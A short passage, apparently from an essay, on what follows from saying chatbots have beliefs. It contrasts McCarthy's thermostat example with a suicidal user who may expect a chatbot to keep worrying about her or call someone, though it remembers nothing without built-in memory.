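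Others, like Jessica in her post on McCarthy's essay, are less concerned with whether chatbots have beliefs than with the effects of saying they do. A householder who says that the thermostat thinks the room is warm won't expect it to care whether she is comfortable. A suicidal person who hears that a chatbot believes she is in danger may expect it to keep worrying about her after she closes the chat, and perhaps to call somebody. The ascription may be true, but the chatbot will remember her the next day only if its developers gave it a memory.
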